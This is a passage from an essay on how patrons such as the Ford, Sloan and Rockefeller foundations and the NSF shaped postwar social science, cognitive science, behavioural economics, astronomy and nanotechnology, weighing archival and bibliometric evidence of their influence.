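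Bernard Berelson, the director of Ford's programme, described its goal as "scientifically validated generalizations" about how people behave and why. Ford favoured statistics, mathematical models and teams drawn from several disciplines. It had little interest in legal and historical studies of institutions or in arguments about what a good society would be, and it refused to give departments money to spend as they liked. Most of its grants went to psychologists and sociologists, because its officers thought political science was less advanced.

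In 1950 the Ford Foundation began by offering universities grants they had not requested. The University of California, Berkeley received $300,000 without submitting a formal application. Ford also made small awards to individuals. *Faculty Members Get Ford Grants* (The Harvard Crimson, 1952) reported 45 grants of $5,500. The foundation paid for SSRC summer workshops in mathematics, which required only one semester of college mathematics. The largest commitment was $10.35 million for the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in California, where scholars spent a semester or a year away from teaching.

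Ford's trustees closed the programme in 1957. Berelson thought the programme might have made enemies by starting things itself, by refusing to hand out free departmental funds and by seeming to have a "line". He was also disappointed that the California centre had become "a kind of retreat" when he had wanted it to lead new developments in the field.

### Berkeley and Stanford

The programme had some of its clearest effects in political science, a field its officers had largely passed over. Behaviouralists there studied voters, parties and interest groups, often with surveys, and looked for general laws of political behaviour. Hauptmann describes a "ripple effect" visible only after the programme ended.

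Berkeley took eight years to start spending its 1950 Ford grant, and then used much of it for a survey research centre and a centre for social science theory. The institute that housed them also gave small grants to professors in several departments. In 1958 a university administrator reminded the institute's director that Ford would want reports, and that they should be ready to "defend our judgments in classing projects as 'behavioral'". Hauptmann thinks the institute weakened the departments' control over social science, though she says she cannot prove it.

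The evidence from Stanford is better because it allows a comparison between what the department wanted and what the university did. It comes from a 1997 book by the historian Rebecca Lowen, which Hauptmann draws on. After its political theorist died in 1957, the department recommended hiring both the traditional theorist Mulford Sibley and the behaviouralist Heinz Eulau. The provost, Frederick Terman, started his own search for a prominent behaviouralist. The department got its way at first, but Stanford later denied Sibley tenure, and in 1963 and 1964 it hired two leading behaviouralists. Lowen believes the department would have stayed more varied if its own members had decided.

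Sibley's case is hard to attribute to funding alone, because he campaigned against nuclear tests, which irritated the administration, and the department had also chosen a behaviouralist. But Terman also regarded Sibley as a financial loss because he was unlikely to win outside grants. The funder had shown little interest in political science, yet it had given the university a reason to prefer one kind of political scientist.

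### The National Science Foundation's cautious entry

The NSF moved more slowly. Harry Alpert, the sociologist who ran its first social science programme in the 1950s, proposed a partnership with the natural sciences and left applied research on contentious problems to private foundations. A 1954 board report, which Brooks quotes, limited support to work that mattered to the country's welfare and defence and was rigorous, objective, verifiable, general and "convergent with the natural sciences".

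Brooks explains that "convergent" referred to topics as well as methods. The NSF supported the history, philosophy and sociology of science early on because their subject was natural science, even though such work could lack the rigour it otherwise wanted. Interpretive research, which studies what actions mean to the people involved, fitted the criteria badly, as did arguments about values.

In 1958 the social sciences received $600,000 of the NSF's $16.3 million research budget, or just under 4%. Their funding grew from $2.2 million in 1960 to $15.3 million in 1969, and they gained their own division. Some researchers won funding by describing their work differently. In *Retrofitting Social Science for the Practical & Moral*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former student of Eulau's recalls that the NSF paid for interviews with members of 57 city councils as basic research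 on group dynamics, not as political science.

*Political Science as a Dependent Variable* examines all 2,962 awards that the NSF's political science programme made between 1965 and 2020. Most of the money went to quantitative research, and almost none went to normative, critical or interpretive work. The awards alone don't show whether the NSF rejected such work or researchers had stopped applying.

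### Solovey's argument

In *Social Science for What?* (2020), Solovey argues that these early choices had lasting effects. He calls the NSF's strategy "scientistic", meaning it treated the natural sciences as the standard for all research. In his account, social scientists adopted the strategy because they were politically weak. The NSF then built it into its rules for choosing projects, which rewarded quantitative, value-neutral work and excluded other approaches. This fits Porter's account of experts who must answer to distrustful outsiders.

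Alpert's own views are some of the best evidence for this. *Finding Sociology in Its Funding?* (Zampieri and Bortolini, 2022) summarises Solovey's finding that Alpert privately favoured applied research and interpretive approaches. If so, he was applying standards he only partly shared, because he thought they were what the NSF would accept.

The strategy won funding but did not secure it for the long term. According to CSPO (2026), the president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed eliminating the NSF's social science directorate.

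### Ideals that were already there

Many social scientists wanted to be more like natural scientists before Ford or the NSF paid them to be. Some political scientists were already studying the behaviouralists' main topics in the 1920s and 1930s. Economists are a harder case for Solovey's argument. *Marginal to the Revolution* (Pooley and Solovey, 2010) found that leading postwar economists shared the behavioural sciences movement's fondness for mathematics and general laws, yet largely ignored the movement itself. Ford's programme can't explain the ideals of people who mostly stayed out of it. Economists did have other patrons with similar tastes, though, including the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began with Air Force sponsorship and working capital from Ford.

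Hauptmann replies that an approach can have forerunners without being common. In her 2012 article *The Ford Foundation and the rise of behavioralism in political science*, she argues that Ford backed behavioralism when it had few adherents in the discipline, and that the money sped up its rise.

The most direct test of whether funding made American sociology more quantitative is Jennifer Platt's *Has Funding Made a Difference to Research Methods?* (1996), which compared funded and unfunded research articles. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, the quantitative share rose from 60% to 92% among funded articles and from 35% to 67% among unfunded ones. Both shares rose by 32 percentage points, and Platt concluded that funding was not responsible for the trend.

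Platt's figures don't quite settle the question. Funded articles were always more quantitative, and they grew from under a fifth of the sample to more than three-fifths, so the changing mix accounts for roughly a quarter of the overall rise in quantitative work. But funded articles may have been more quantitative because surveys are expensive and the people who run them need grants. A bigger problem is that unfunded sociologists read the same journals and compete for the same jobs as funded ones. If patrons changed the norms of the whole discipline, unfunded work would change too, and that effect would not show up in her comparison.

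The timing suggests that postwar funders may have encouraged quantitative work. Among unfunded articles, the quantitative share was 41% in the 1920s, 47% in the 1930s and 35% in the 1940s, so the sustained rise came only after the war. But the war had also given many social scientists practice in large surveys. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer, for instance, had led a big team studying American soldiers.

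Zampieri and Bortolini also doubt that the patrons shut out other approaches as firmly as Solovey suggests. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, Solovey's main example of an interpretive scholar the NSF did not favour, did his fieldwork in Java with a Ford-sponsored team and spent a year at Ford's California centre. From 1964 to 1970, the National Institute of Mental Health paid his salary for studies in "the theory of culture". Geertz had powerful sponsors, so his career is weak evidence about less well-connected researchers, but it does show that one patron's preferences mattered less when there were several.

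### A summer seminar on simulating thought

In the summer of 1958, twenty social scientists spent three weeks at RAND in Santa Monica learning to simulate human thinking on a computer. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) ran the seminar, and Ford was one of its patrons. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, whose work later became part of the foundations of cognitive science, directed it. The participants studied programs that carried out complex mental tasks and learned a programming language that Newell, Simon and a colleague had written.

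They were also learning a new standard for theories. Newell and Simon held that "the program is the theory". A psychologist who accepted this had to state an explanation precisely enough for a computer to run it, and could then inspect every step.

The historian Hunter Heyck compared what participants and staff published before and after the SSRC's seminar in *Simulating Cognition*. Nearly half noticeably changed their topics or methods. Robert Abelson, who had worked on the statistics of measurement, was soon simulating belief systems and presidential elections. Bert Green moved from measurement theory to computer models of thinking. Roughly half of the participants largely carried on as before, though none seems to have rejected the computer.

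Heyck acknowledges that some of the successful applicants would have taken up simulation anyway, since they were interested enough to apply. Comparing them with rejected applicants would help, as it did in Mancuso and Broström's study of targeted grants.

The seminar's effect on whole disciplines is much less certain. Heyck surveyed the leading journals of five social sciences and found that perhaps 12 of more than 1,200 articles before 1950 did anything like modelling. By 1960 about 25% did, and Heyck gives the seminar part of the credit. But two years is a very short time for twenty people to change five disciplines. In 1960 the figure was already 48% in the main political science journal and only 18% in *Psychological Review*, although the organisers most wanted to change psychology. Modelling must have been spreading by other routes.

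The seminar probably had more influence through what its members did next. Simon, Green and two of the staff, George Miller and Carl Hovland, later advised another funder, the National Institute of Mental Health, and helped persuade it to pay for computers in psychological research.

### Fisher, Bulmer and the archives

In 1983 and 1984, the sociologists Donald Fisher and Martin Bulmer argued in the journal *Sociology* about whether foundations impose an ideology or support what scholars already want to do. They were writing about Rockefeller money between the wars, especially the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, a large fund for social science under Beardsley Ruml.

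Fisher started from the idea of hegemony, which holds that a dominant class rules partly by making its outlook seem like common sense. On this view, a foundation doesn't have to dictate conclusions. Rockefeller philanthropy, he wrote, helped reproduce a "faith in objectivity, professionalism, science and the academy", which let experts present solutions to social problems as if no political choice were involved. Kay later made a similar argument about Rockefeller-funded biology.

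Bulmer started from what the officers and scholars were trying to do. According to Turner's *Bulmer and the Historical Sensibility* (2022), he saw the fund's aims as mainly scientific and concerned with improving research. If he was right, a shared belief in objectivity is not a sign of class interest, since officers and professors could both have wanted better evidence.

Some documents support Bulmer. A 1929 Rockefeller policy paper called it "inadvisable to attempt to influence the findings or conclusions of research" by choosing the people, problems or methods. But foundations had reasons to write such things. The Rockefeller bodies guarded carefully against accusations of self-interest, as Seim describes in *Rockefeller Philanthropy and the Development of the Social Sciences, 1913-1933*. Officers' accounts of their own practice were not always reliable either. Weaver said in an oral history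 that the choice of problem was "almost always unimportant" in judging a proposal, although he had built his programme by choosing projects to fit a plan.

Dated letters and drafts are better evidence than policy statements, because they can show who proposed an idea first and whether a scholar's plans changed before the money came. Refused applications would be even more useful. If Fisher is right, officers turned away competent scholars who questioned the existing social order or the ideal of neutral expertise, while if Bulmer is right, they refused work they thought was poor, whatever its politics. Successful grants can't show which view is right, because an officer and a grantee who already agreed had no reason to argue in writing.

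Letters to Berkeley and Stanford in Ford's records show that in the 1950s the foundation acted before any faculty member had applied. But academics also influenced the foundation. Ford's plan for the California centre was close to failing, both inside the foundation and among academics, until Stouffer defended it at a crucial meeting. In 1957, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Berelson drew up a list of possible fellows and then asked the anthropologist Margaret Mead to criticise it.

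Ford did more than follow scholars, as Fisher would expect. But it mainly pressed on them a view of how to do science, which is closer to Bulmer's account of foundations' aims. Marquis's wish to get away from reform and socialism is the strongest sign of a political motive, but he could equally have wanted to protect the programme from attack. Berelson's office files, which include grant proposals and correspondence, are one place to look for applications that would show which it was.

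## The Sloan Foundation's time-limited programmes since the 1970s

Ford's behavioural sciences programme lasted six years, and its director suspected that it had closed partly because it had made enemies. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which the head of General Motors set up in 1934, closes programmes routinely. Since the 1970s, it has typically chosen a young or neglected area of research, supported it for about a decade and then left, hoping that universities, government agencies or other foundations would continue the parts worth keeping.

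The Sloan Foundation's research interests change quickly. Its *1999 Annual Report* (1999) lists neuroscience, computational molecular biology, astrophysics and marine science among the areas where the foundation funded research directly. Of these, only marine science remains in its *2006 Annual Report* (2006), alongside new areas such as the indoor environment.

The foundation also runs a nearly permanent programme of research fellowships. According to the Sloan Foundation's *2004 Annual Report* (2004), the fellowships had by then run for 49 years and given about $104 million to more than 3,900 young scientists. Committees of scientists from each discipline chose the fellows, who received $40,000 over two years and could spend it largely as they liked. This kind of support lets the scientists in a field choose its questions. The fellowships also softened the effect of Sloan's withdrawal from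 a field. In 2004, 16 of the 116 new fellows were neuroscientists and 12 were computational or evolutionary molecular biologists, although the foundation had all but stopped running programmes in those areas.

### How a funder leaves

The Census of Marine Life, an international survey of ocean species, was time-limited by design, and its organisers planned to publish it in 2010. Sloan gave $2.24 million to the Washington consortium that managed the work internationally, and the consortium raised about $1.1 million in matching funds. For the census's database of where species live, Sloan paid Rutgers University to run the central office, and partners around the world raised about $15 million. The database's leaders wanted government agencies and international bodies to maintain it by 2010, and UNESCO's oceanographic commission adopted it in 2009.

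When grantees know that a funder will leave, they have to satisfy whoever might fund them next as well as the current funder. For the ocean database, this meant checking the quality of the data and signing formal agreements with the organisations that supplied it. The agencies that manage the sea are obvious candidates to take over such a database, but a new research field may have no obvious successor to its funder, in which case its members have to persuade university departments to hire them.

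Ending a programme also provides evidence about whether researchers care about the topic or only about the grants, which is hard to tell while the funder is still paying. Work that continues afterwards has found another supporter. A collapse is harder to interpret, because good work can also fail to find one.

### Cognitive science before Sloan

Cognitive science studies how minds perceive, remember, reason and use language, usually by treating thought as a kind of information processing. Its main ideas are about twenty years older than Sloan's interest in it. The psychologist George Miller, who had been on the staff of the 1958 simulation seminar at RAND, was involved from the start. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) dates the field's conception to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Newell and Simon presented their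 "logic machine", a computer program that proved theorems, the linguist Noam Chomsky presented a new theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left convinced that all three lines of work addressed parts of the same problem.

Until then, most American experimental psychologists had been behaviourists, who held that scientific psychology should study only observable behaviour. In 1960, Miller and Jerome Bruner opened a Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, another foundation. Organised programmes followed at the University of Chicago and Hampshire College around 1970, according to *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993), the report of a workshop for the NSF. The journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977. Its four founders were two researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and two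 psychologists with leanings towards AI, according to *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019).

So Sloan did not supply the ideas, the first centres, the journal or the name "cognitive science", which Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, say was in place by 1975. The name competed with "cognitive studies" at Harvard and "information-processing psychology" at Carnegie Mellon. Miller recalls that the choice didn't really matter until 1976, when Sloan became interested.

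### The 1978 report and the grants

Sloan had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience, and two of its vice-presidents thought the next step, which they named "cognitive science", was to connect the brain with the mind. In 1977, Miller learned that Kenneth Klivington, on the foundation's staff, had been talking to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT and was thinking of recommending AI. Miller lobbied against this, "shamelessly" by his own account. He told the foundation that its money would be spent on computers, and that AI was only part of a larger movement involving at least six disciplines: psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy. Critics had been saying that Sloan was turning into part of MIT's endowment, so a broader range of disciplines suited the foundation.

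If Miller remembers this correctly, Sloan's worry about its reputation helped set the field's official boundaries. He was writing 25 years later about an argument he had won, so he may overstate his own part, though the story doesn't flatter him much. It fits neither a funder imposing its plan nor one simply following scholars, because Sloan wanted a field that joined brain and mind, and Miller, who wanted the money spent differently, told it what the field contained.

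Sloan then asked a committee from the various disciplines to report on the state of the art. It met once, in Kansas City. The members knew their own subjects and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others, and after some hours they grew unwilling to judge one another's fields. Each wrote a summary of their own discipline, and Miller and two other editors "patched together" a report. The report defined the common objective as discovering how the mind represents and computes and how the brain makes this possible.

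The report's one figure became much better known than its text. It showed the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon, with a line between two disciplines if a recognised area of research already used the tools of both. Psycholinguistics, for example, joined psychology to linguistics. The committee found such areas for eleven of the fifteen possible pairs.

Many of the researchers whom the report described disliked it. The psychologist Howard Gardner, whose book *The Mind's New Science* (1985) is the standard early history of the field, called the opposition fierce. He thought cognitive scientists objected because they had no agreed assumptions or methods, so each tended to treat a favourite approach as the whole field. Sloan nevertheless accepted the report after a second committee of experts reviewed it.

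Gardner put the foundation's commitment at up to $15 million over five to seven years, later raised to about $20 million. Allowing for inflation, that was roughly a quarter of what Ford had spent on the behavioural sciences. Sloan funded research centres at universities including MIT, Berkeley, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, San Diego, and required them to use the money to promote communication between disciplines. According to Stillings, it also paid for three conferences on how to teach cognitive science. Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell Medical School used one of the smaller grants to start work that grew into cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces mental abilities.

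Seminars and symposia flourished for several years, but Sloan turned to other work in the 1980s. Miller calls it unfortunate that the foundation did not follow up.

### "What happened to cognitive science?"

"What happened to cognitive science?", published by Rafael Núñez and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019, examined whether the six disciplines of cognitive science had merged into one field. It used four indicators: the departments where contributors to the journal *Cognitive Science* worked, the journals linked to *Cognitive Science* by citations, the courses that cognitive science programmes taught, and the doctoral training of those programmes' teaching staff.

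The journal had not stayed balanced across disciplines. Bender (2019) explains in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* that the first indicator, author affiliations, covered all 1,020 articles published since 2000. Psychology departments accounted for more than half of the affiliations, computer science for 8.5%, neuroscience for 7%, philosophy for 3% and anthropology for 1%. Fewer than 10% were with departments or programmes in cognitive science itself. Between 2000 and 2014, the number of journals in the citation network fell by 23%, and the computer science journals dropped out. Cognitive science programmes had no common curriculum, and none of the doctoral programmes had a faculty member with a background in anthropology. Núñez and colleagues concluded that the collaborating disciplines had failed to become a coherent field.

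Eleven commentaries followed in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, and several disputed what the founders had wanted. Gentner wrote to Don Norman and Allan Collins, who had helped found the journal *Cognitive Science* and the Cognitive Science Society. Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition. Collins said he hadn't thought about it, and that they just wanted a journal for people working on related issues. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science*, also argued that many early researchers never intended a unified field.

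But Norman and Collins founded a journal and a society. Miller, who helped write the report for Sloan, was still drawn in 2003 to "the original dream of a unified science", even though he had come to prefer "cognitive sciences" in the plural. The founders seem to have wanted different things, and Sloan heard the unified version. The test that Núñez and colleagues applied is therefore a fairer test of Sloan's programme than of the whole field.

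Other replies questioned the indicators. Bender points to one article by two anthropologically minded authors that cited 51 sources. More than half were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals, so a count of journals would have missed nearly all of them. She also found that 13 of 42 special topics in the society's second journal included anthropological work. Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, objects that an author's department doesn't tell us what kind of research the author did, since a psychologist can draw on linguistics without leaving the psychology department. He also thinks psychology belongs at the centre, because a project that combines, say, linguistics and AI isn't about the mind unless it uses what psychologists know.

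Authors' descriptions of their own papers partly avoid the problem. Gentner reports Cooper's analysis of the fields that authors selected when submitting to *Cognitive Science*. Psychology fell from 78.0% of submissions in 2002–2006 to 70.7% in 2015–2019. Coltheart's later figures look much lower because they are shares of all the fields selected, but they convert to about 68% of submissions in 2020 and 62% in 2021. Psychology is still dominant, but its share is no longer growing. Between Cooper's two periods, AI and computer science fell more than psychology did, from 25.3% of submissions to 11.6%. Many AI researchers had moved to industry, where they had no need to think about human cognition.

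Gentner accepts that psychology has too much weight, and one remedy she proposes is for reviewers to stop insisting that every paper include an experiment on human subjects. Such experiments are normal practice in psychology, but a computer scientist might offer a simulation and a linguist an analysis of texts. Once psychologists supplied most of the papers, and presumably most of the reviews, researchers from other fields had to meet psychology's standard of evidence to be published.

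The evidence doesn't show that Sloan, or its departure, caused the shift towards psychology. Psychologists wrote roughly a quarter of the papers Gentner sampled from 1978 and over half of those from 2008, so most of the shift came after the programme. But psychology is a much larger discipline than anthropology or philosophy, and it could have come to dominate an open journal whatever the foundation did. The obvious test would be to compare universities that received Sloan grants with similar ones that didn't, but nobody has done this.

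In *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin’* (2020), Núñez and colleagues answered the commentaries by restating their distinction. They argued that cognitive science began with several disciplines working side by side and has stayed that way.

### A discipline or a label

According to Gardner, people in the early years of the programme joked about waking up to find that they had been cognitive scientists all their lives. Some of what Sloan achieved was clearly this kind of relabelling. Researchers who already studied memory or grammar had a new reason to call their work cognitive science in their proposals.

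Universities did adopt the label, and by 1993 Stillings counted more than 40 undergraduate programmes. Most were run jointly by existing departments, and only a few universities, such as Brown, MIT and San Diego, had a department of cognitive science. Starting a programme meant persuading established departments to share staff, students and space, and some of those involved feared for their chances of tenure. Many programmes reused courses that other departments already taught. The workshop's participants asked for stronger agreement on what the major should contain and for a new round of money from government and foundations. Several years after Sloan had left, the field still had no funder for the work that no single department would pay for.

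On this evidence, Sloan built a lasting meeting place rather than a discipline, in the sense of a field that trains its own members and gives them jobs. Gentner argues that this was more useful, because a field with a fixed theory might have shut out the artificial neural networks of the 1980s, which challenged the founders' view of thought as the manipulation of symbols. Instead, both sides argued in the same journal. *Stabilizing cognition*, a study of the 1978 report, likewise argues that the field's institutions allowed several versions of "cognition" to coexist from the start.

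Cognitive neuroscience is the strongest evidence for the programme. It had a clearer object of study, the brain, and soon attracted its own funding. Pennisi reported in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that the McDonnell and Pew foundations put up $12 million to establish it as a discipline. This looks like crowding in, but indirect, since the new money went to an offshoot rather than to the six-discipline field that Sloan had funded. New brain-imaging methods were also drawing people in by then.

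### Behavioural economics

Sloan's next interdisciplinary venture cost far less. Eric Wanner, a psychologist who was then a vice-president of the foundation, wanted to bring psychology into economics. In 1982, he asked for advice from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who had shown that people's judgements depart systematically from economists' model of rational choice. In his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, Kahneman recalled telling Wanner that there was no honest way to spend a lot of money on the idea, because funders can't force people to take an interest in another discipline. He and Tversky saw little point in paying psychologists to lecture economists, and suggested supporting the few economists who were willing to listen.

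Wanner followed this advice. An early grant let the economist Richard Thaler spend the academic year 1984–85 with Kahneman in Vancouver. In 1986, Wanner became president of the Russell Sage Foundation, a smaller foundation devoted to social science, and the programme moved there with him. Russell Sage handed much of the selection to a committee of researchers in 1992, and in 1994 it began summer schools for doctoral students and young faculty. Kahneman won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002 and Thaler won it in 2017.

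The prizes, like Beadle's count of Rockefeller laureates, are weak evidence of the funders' influence. Kahneman and Tversky had published their main theory of choice in a leading economics journal in 1979, and Thaler was already working on its implications. The decision to back economists probably did affect how the field developed. Its members had to convince economics journals and win jobs in economics departments, so they learned to present psychological findings as amendments to a formal model of choice. In return, they gained a large discipline that would hire them under its own name, which most cognitive scientists never had. Sloan's departure did little damage because the officer who understood the programme had found it a new home.

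### Theoretical neuroscience

In 1994, Sloan began funding centres of theoretical neurobiology at five American institutions: Brandeis, New York University, the California Institute of Technology, the Salk Institute and the University of California, San Francisco. Neuroscientists were recording far more data from brain cells than their theories could explain. Sloan was bringing physicists' mathematics into biology, as Weaver had brought their instruments in the 1930s. The centres recruited young physicists, mathematicians and engineers and placed them close to experimental laboratories, so they could learn what the data meant and build models that experimenters could test.

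The Swartz Foundation, which specialises in this kind of research, joined the programme around 2000 and continued it as Sloan withdrew. By 2004, Sloan's direct spending on theoretical neurobiology had fallen to $16,000, for a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The Sloan Foundation's *2005 Annual Report* (2005) no longer lists the field in its contents.

A generalist funder had thus handed the area to a specialist one. This gave the centres a patron committed to their field but also made them dependent on a single donor's continued interest. The newcomers could also find security in an ordinary post in neuroscience, physics or biology. The money seems to have changed who worked on the brain more than which questions they asked, since the experimental laboratories were already working on many of those questions. It is unclear how many of the physicists would have moved into brain research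 anyway. Some, such as John Hopfield, had taken up neural networks in the early 1980s without any such programme.

### The microbiology of buildings

When Sloan started its programme on indoor microbes, hardly anyone was studying the subject as a whole. People in rich countries spend most of their lives indoors, but microbiologists had rarely studied buildings unless someone fell ill. In 2004 the programme made its first grant, $2.5 million to a centre run by the geneticist Craig Venter to study the air of New York City. The foundation hoped the research might make buildings healthier or better able to withstand a biological attack, which many people feared after the anthrax letters of 2001.

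New technology made the project possible. More than 90% of microbes won't grow in a laboratory, so culturing missed most of them. Venter's team instead sequenced all the DNA in a sample at once. They had already tried this on water from the Sargasso Sea, where they found DNA from at least 1,800 species at a cost of nearly $2 million. In New York, they planned to sample the air inside a tall building and on its roof, and put the sequences in a public database.

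Later grants brought microbiologists together with engineers and architects. A centre at the University of Oregon, which opened in 2010 with Sloan money, studied how design choices such as ventilation affect the microbes in a room. The foundation also helped pay for a 2017 report in which the US National Academies set out a research agenda for the field that federal agencies could adopt. It wound the programme down in the late 2010s and turned to the chemistry of indoor air.

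Sequencing became so cheap in these years that biologists were soon cataloguing microbes in soil, the sea and the human gut. Even without Sloan's funding, some would surely have studied kitchens and offices. They would have been less likely to measure the airflow as well, because that takes an engineer, and few funders of microbiology pay for one.

### The Sloan Digital Sky Survey

In astronomy, Sloan mainly paid for data collection. It gave $10 million in 1992 towards equipment for the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, including a new telescope designed to map the northern sky with unusual accuracy and uniformity. It gave another $10 million in 1999 for five years of observation. In 2004, it agreed to pay $5.4 million of the $14.9 million cost of a three-year extension, on condition that a complete funding plan came first.

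The survey's main scientific purpose was to work out how mass is distributed in the universe. Astronomers were to do this by measuring hundreds of thousands of galaxies and tens of thousands of quasars, which are extremely bright and distant objects. But the team released its data publicly, and many of the results lay outside that purpose. By 2004, astronomers had used the survey to identify a new class of brown dwarfs, faint objects too small to shine as ordinary stars do. They had also compared its map of galaxies with the radiation left over from the Big Bang and found support for dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe.

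Sloan or a university chose who received the cognitive science grants, and recipients were told to talk to other disciplines. The sky survey, by contrast, was open to anyone with an idea and a computer. Astronomers did not need to phrase a question to suit a programme officer, or even to have thought of it when the money was awarded. The survey was also unusually easy for trustees to assess, because they could see a telescope, count the galaxies and know how much of the sky was left to survey without judging which theory of the universe deserved support.

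Shared data still favours some questions over others. A uniform map is very useful for studying large numbers of objects but much less useful for studying things that change, so the 2004 extension had to add a separate search for supernovae, as well as a new survey of the Milky Way. The approach also depends on researchers agreeing about what to measure. Astronomers who disagreed about dark energy could all use the same positions and spectra, but the Kansas City committee would have found it much harder to name one set of measurements that anthropologists, linguists and neuroscientists all needed.

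The sky survey also made it harder for Sloan to end its support after a limited time, as it usually did. With the extension, Sloan would fund the survey for at least fifteen years, because each completed map gave astronomers an idea for another they could make with the same telescope.

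## Nanotechnology before and after federal money, 1986–2006

The Sloan Foundation tried to ensure that its new fields could find other support. In nanotechnology, a small community already had a name, a founding book and a goal when the US government began spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research it also called nanotechnology. Almost none of that money funded work toward the community's goal.

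### Drexler's proposal

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines no bigger than a large molecule that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Chemists normally mix huge numbers of molecules and rely on random collisions to bring the right ones together. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule in a chosen position and press it against the growing product, so that it bonded only there. Drexler called this mechanosynthesis, and later called the whole idea "molecular manufacturing".

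His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT and replaced free-roaming assemblers with desktop factories. Conveyors would carry molecules to tiny devices that joined them into small parts, and larger devices would join those into products. He expected such factories to be extremely productive, because a moving part that is a million times smaller but travels at the same speed completes a million times as many strokes per second.

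Drexler hoped for manufacturing without pollution, great advances in medicine and the settlement of the solar system. He also warned that replicating machines could threaten life on Earth. In the best-known version of this fear, "grey goo", machines copy themselves without limit and destroy whole ecosystems. Both the hope and the fear came from the idea of machines that could make more machines, which would make goods cheap but could also get out of control. Drexler thought somebody would build such machines eventually, so he wanted the United States and its allies to do the research first.

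Few people worked on the idea before 2000. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a California non-profit, to promote it. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist then at Xerox, modelled possible devices and reactions, and a group at NASA's Ames Research Center simulated gears made from carbon nanotubes. Zyvex, a Texas firm, described itself as the first molecular nanotechnology company in the United States. Most of this work was calculation, and nobody had built anything like an assembler.

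The experiments that made the idea look less fanciful came from elsewhere. In 1990 two physicists reported that they had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". But the atoms lay on a nickel crystal cooled almost to absolute zero, and arranging them there was far from building a durable product.

Nanotechnology had critics a decade before the large federal budgets. The journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990) challenged its technical details in *Nanotechnology Critique*, and the historian Patrick McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, quotes a critic from 1991 who preferred the word "nanoreligion". Politicians were more receptive. When Drexler told a Senate subcommittee in 1992 that the technology could be clean and efficient, its chairman, Al Gore, responded enthusiastically.

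### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, turned this interest into a budget. In 1991 he had helped start a small NSF programme on making very fine particles. In 1997 he co-organised a workshop that estimated federal spending on nanotechnology at $115 million a year and compared it with the larger, better-organised programmes of Japan and Europe. Another organiser later told McCray that some scientists were uncomfortable because Roco seemed to have decided beforehand that the United States was behind.

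In March 1999 Roco asked two White House officials for about $500 million, and by the end of a two-hour meeting the officials had chosen nanotechnology over competing proposals. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 at the California Institute of Technology, where the physicist Richard Feynman had given a 1959 talk about arranging atoms one by one. Congress provided $465 million for the first year, an increase of 72%, and by 2005 annual funding was about $1.1 billion.

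The initiative gives no grants itself. It coordinates agencies that each pay for research serving their own missions, as the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains, so they needed a definition that suited all of them. The official one covers work at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), structures with new properties because of their size, and the ability to control matter at the atomic scale. A chemist making catalysts, a materials scientist studying nanotubes or an engineer shrinking transistors could qualify without wanting to build an assembler. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that later looked into Drexler's proposal, lists carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes among the things that count as nanotechnology but not as programmable manufacturing with atomic precision.

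Defining nanotechnology broadly also won political support. McCray contrasts the initiative with the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that opponents said would benefit one small research community and one state. Nanotechnology money could go almost anywhere. Senator Trent Lott liked the prospect of research facilities in states such as Mississippi, and physicists, chemists and engineers saw a way to make up for the stagnant budgets of the 1990s. Jason Gallo (2009), in *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, sees this as an old NSF habit. The agency had been politically weak since its founding, so it protected itself by enlarging the group of scientists who depended on it.

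Of the $1,054 million budget planned for 2006, agencies assigned $244 million to devices and systems, $234 million to basic phenomena and $228 million to materials. They assigned $47 million to nanomanufacturing of every kind, and molecular manufacturing had no category of its own.

### How the name changed its meaning

So many researchers relabelled their work "nanotechnology" to win grants that the word's ordinary meaning changed, which doesn't usually happen with such relabelling. The word no longer described well the work of the people who had made it famous. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, complained that a "vastly broadened definition" had let specialists attach Feynman's prestige to unrelated research. He had by then switched to "molecular manufacturing", and in 2015 he was using "atomically precise manufacturing" when he told Open Philanthropy that "nanotechnology" often meant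 largely unrelated materials science.

Drexler's claim to the word "nanotechnology" is weakened by its earlier use by a Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, who applied it to very precise machining in 1974. Drexler gave the word a new meaning and made it popular. Roco's coalition then changed its meaning again and popularized the new one in much the same way.

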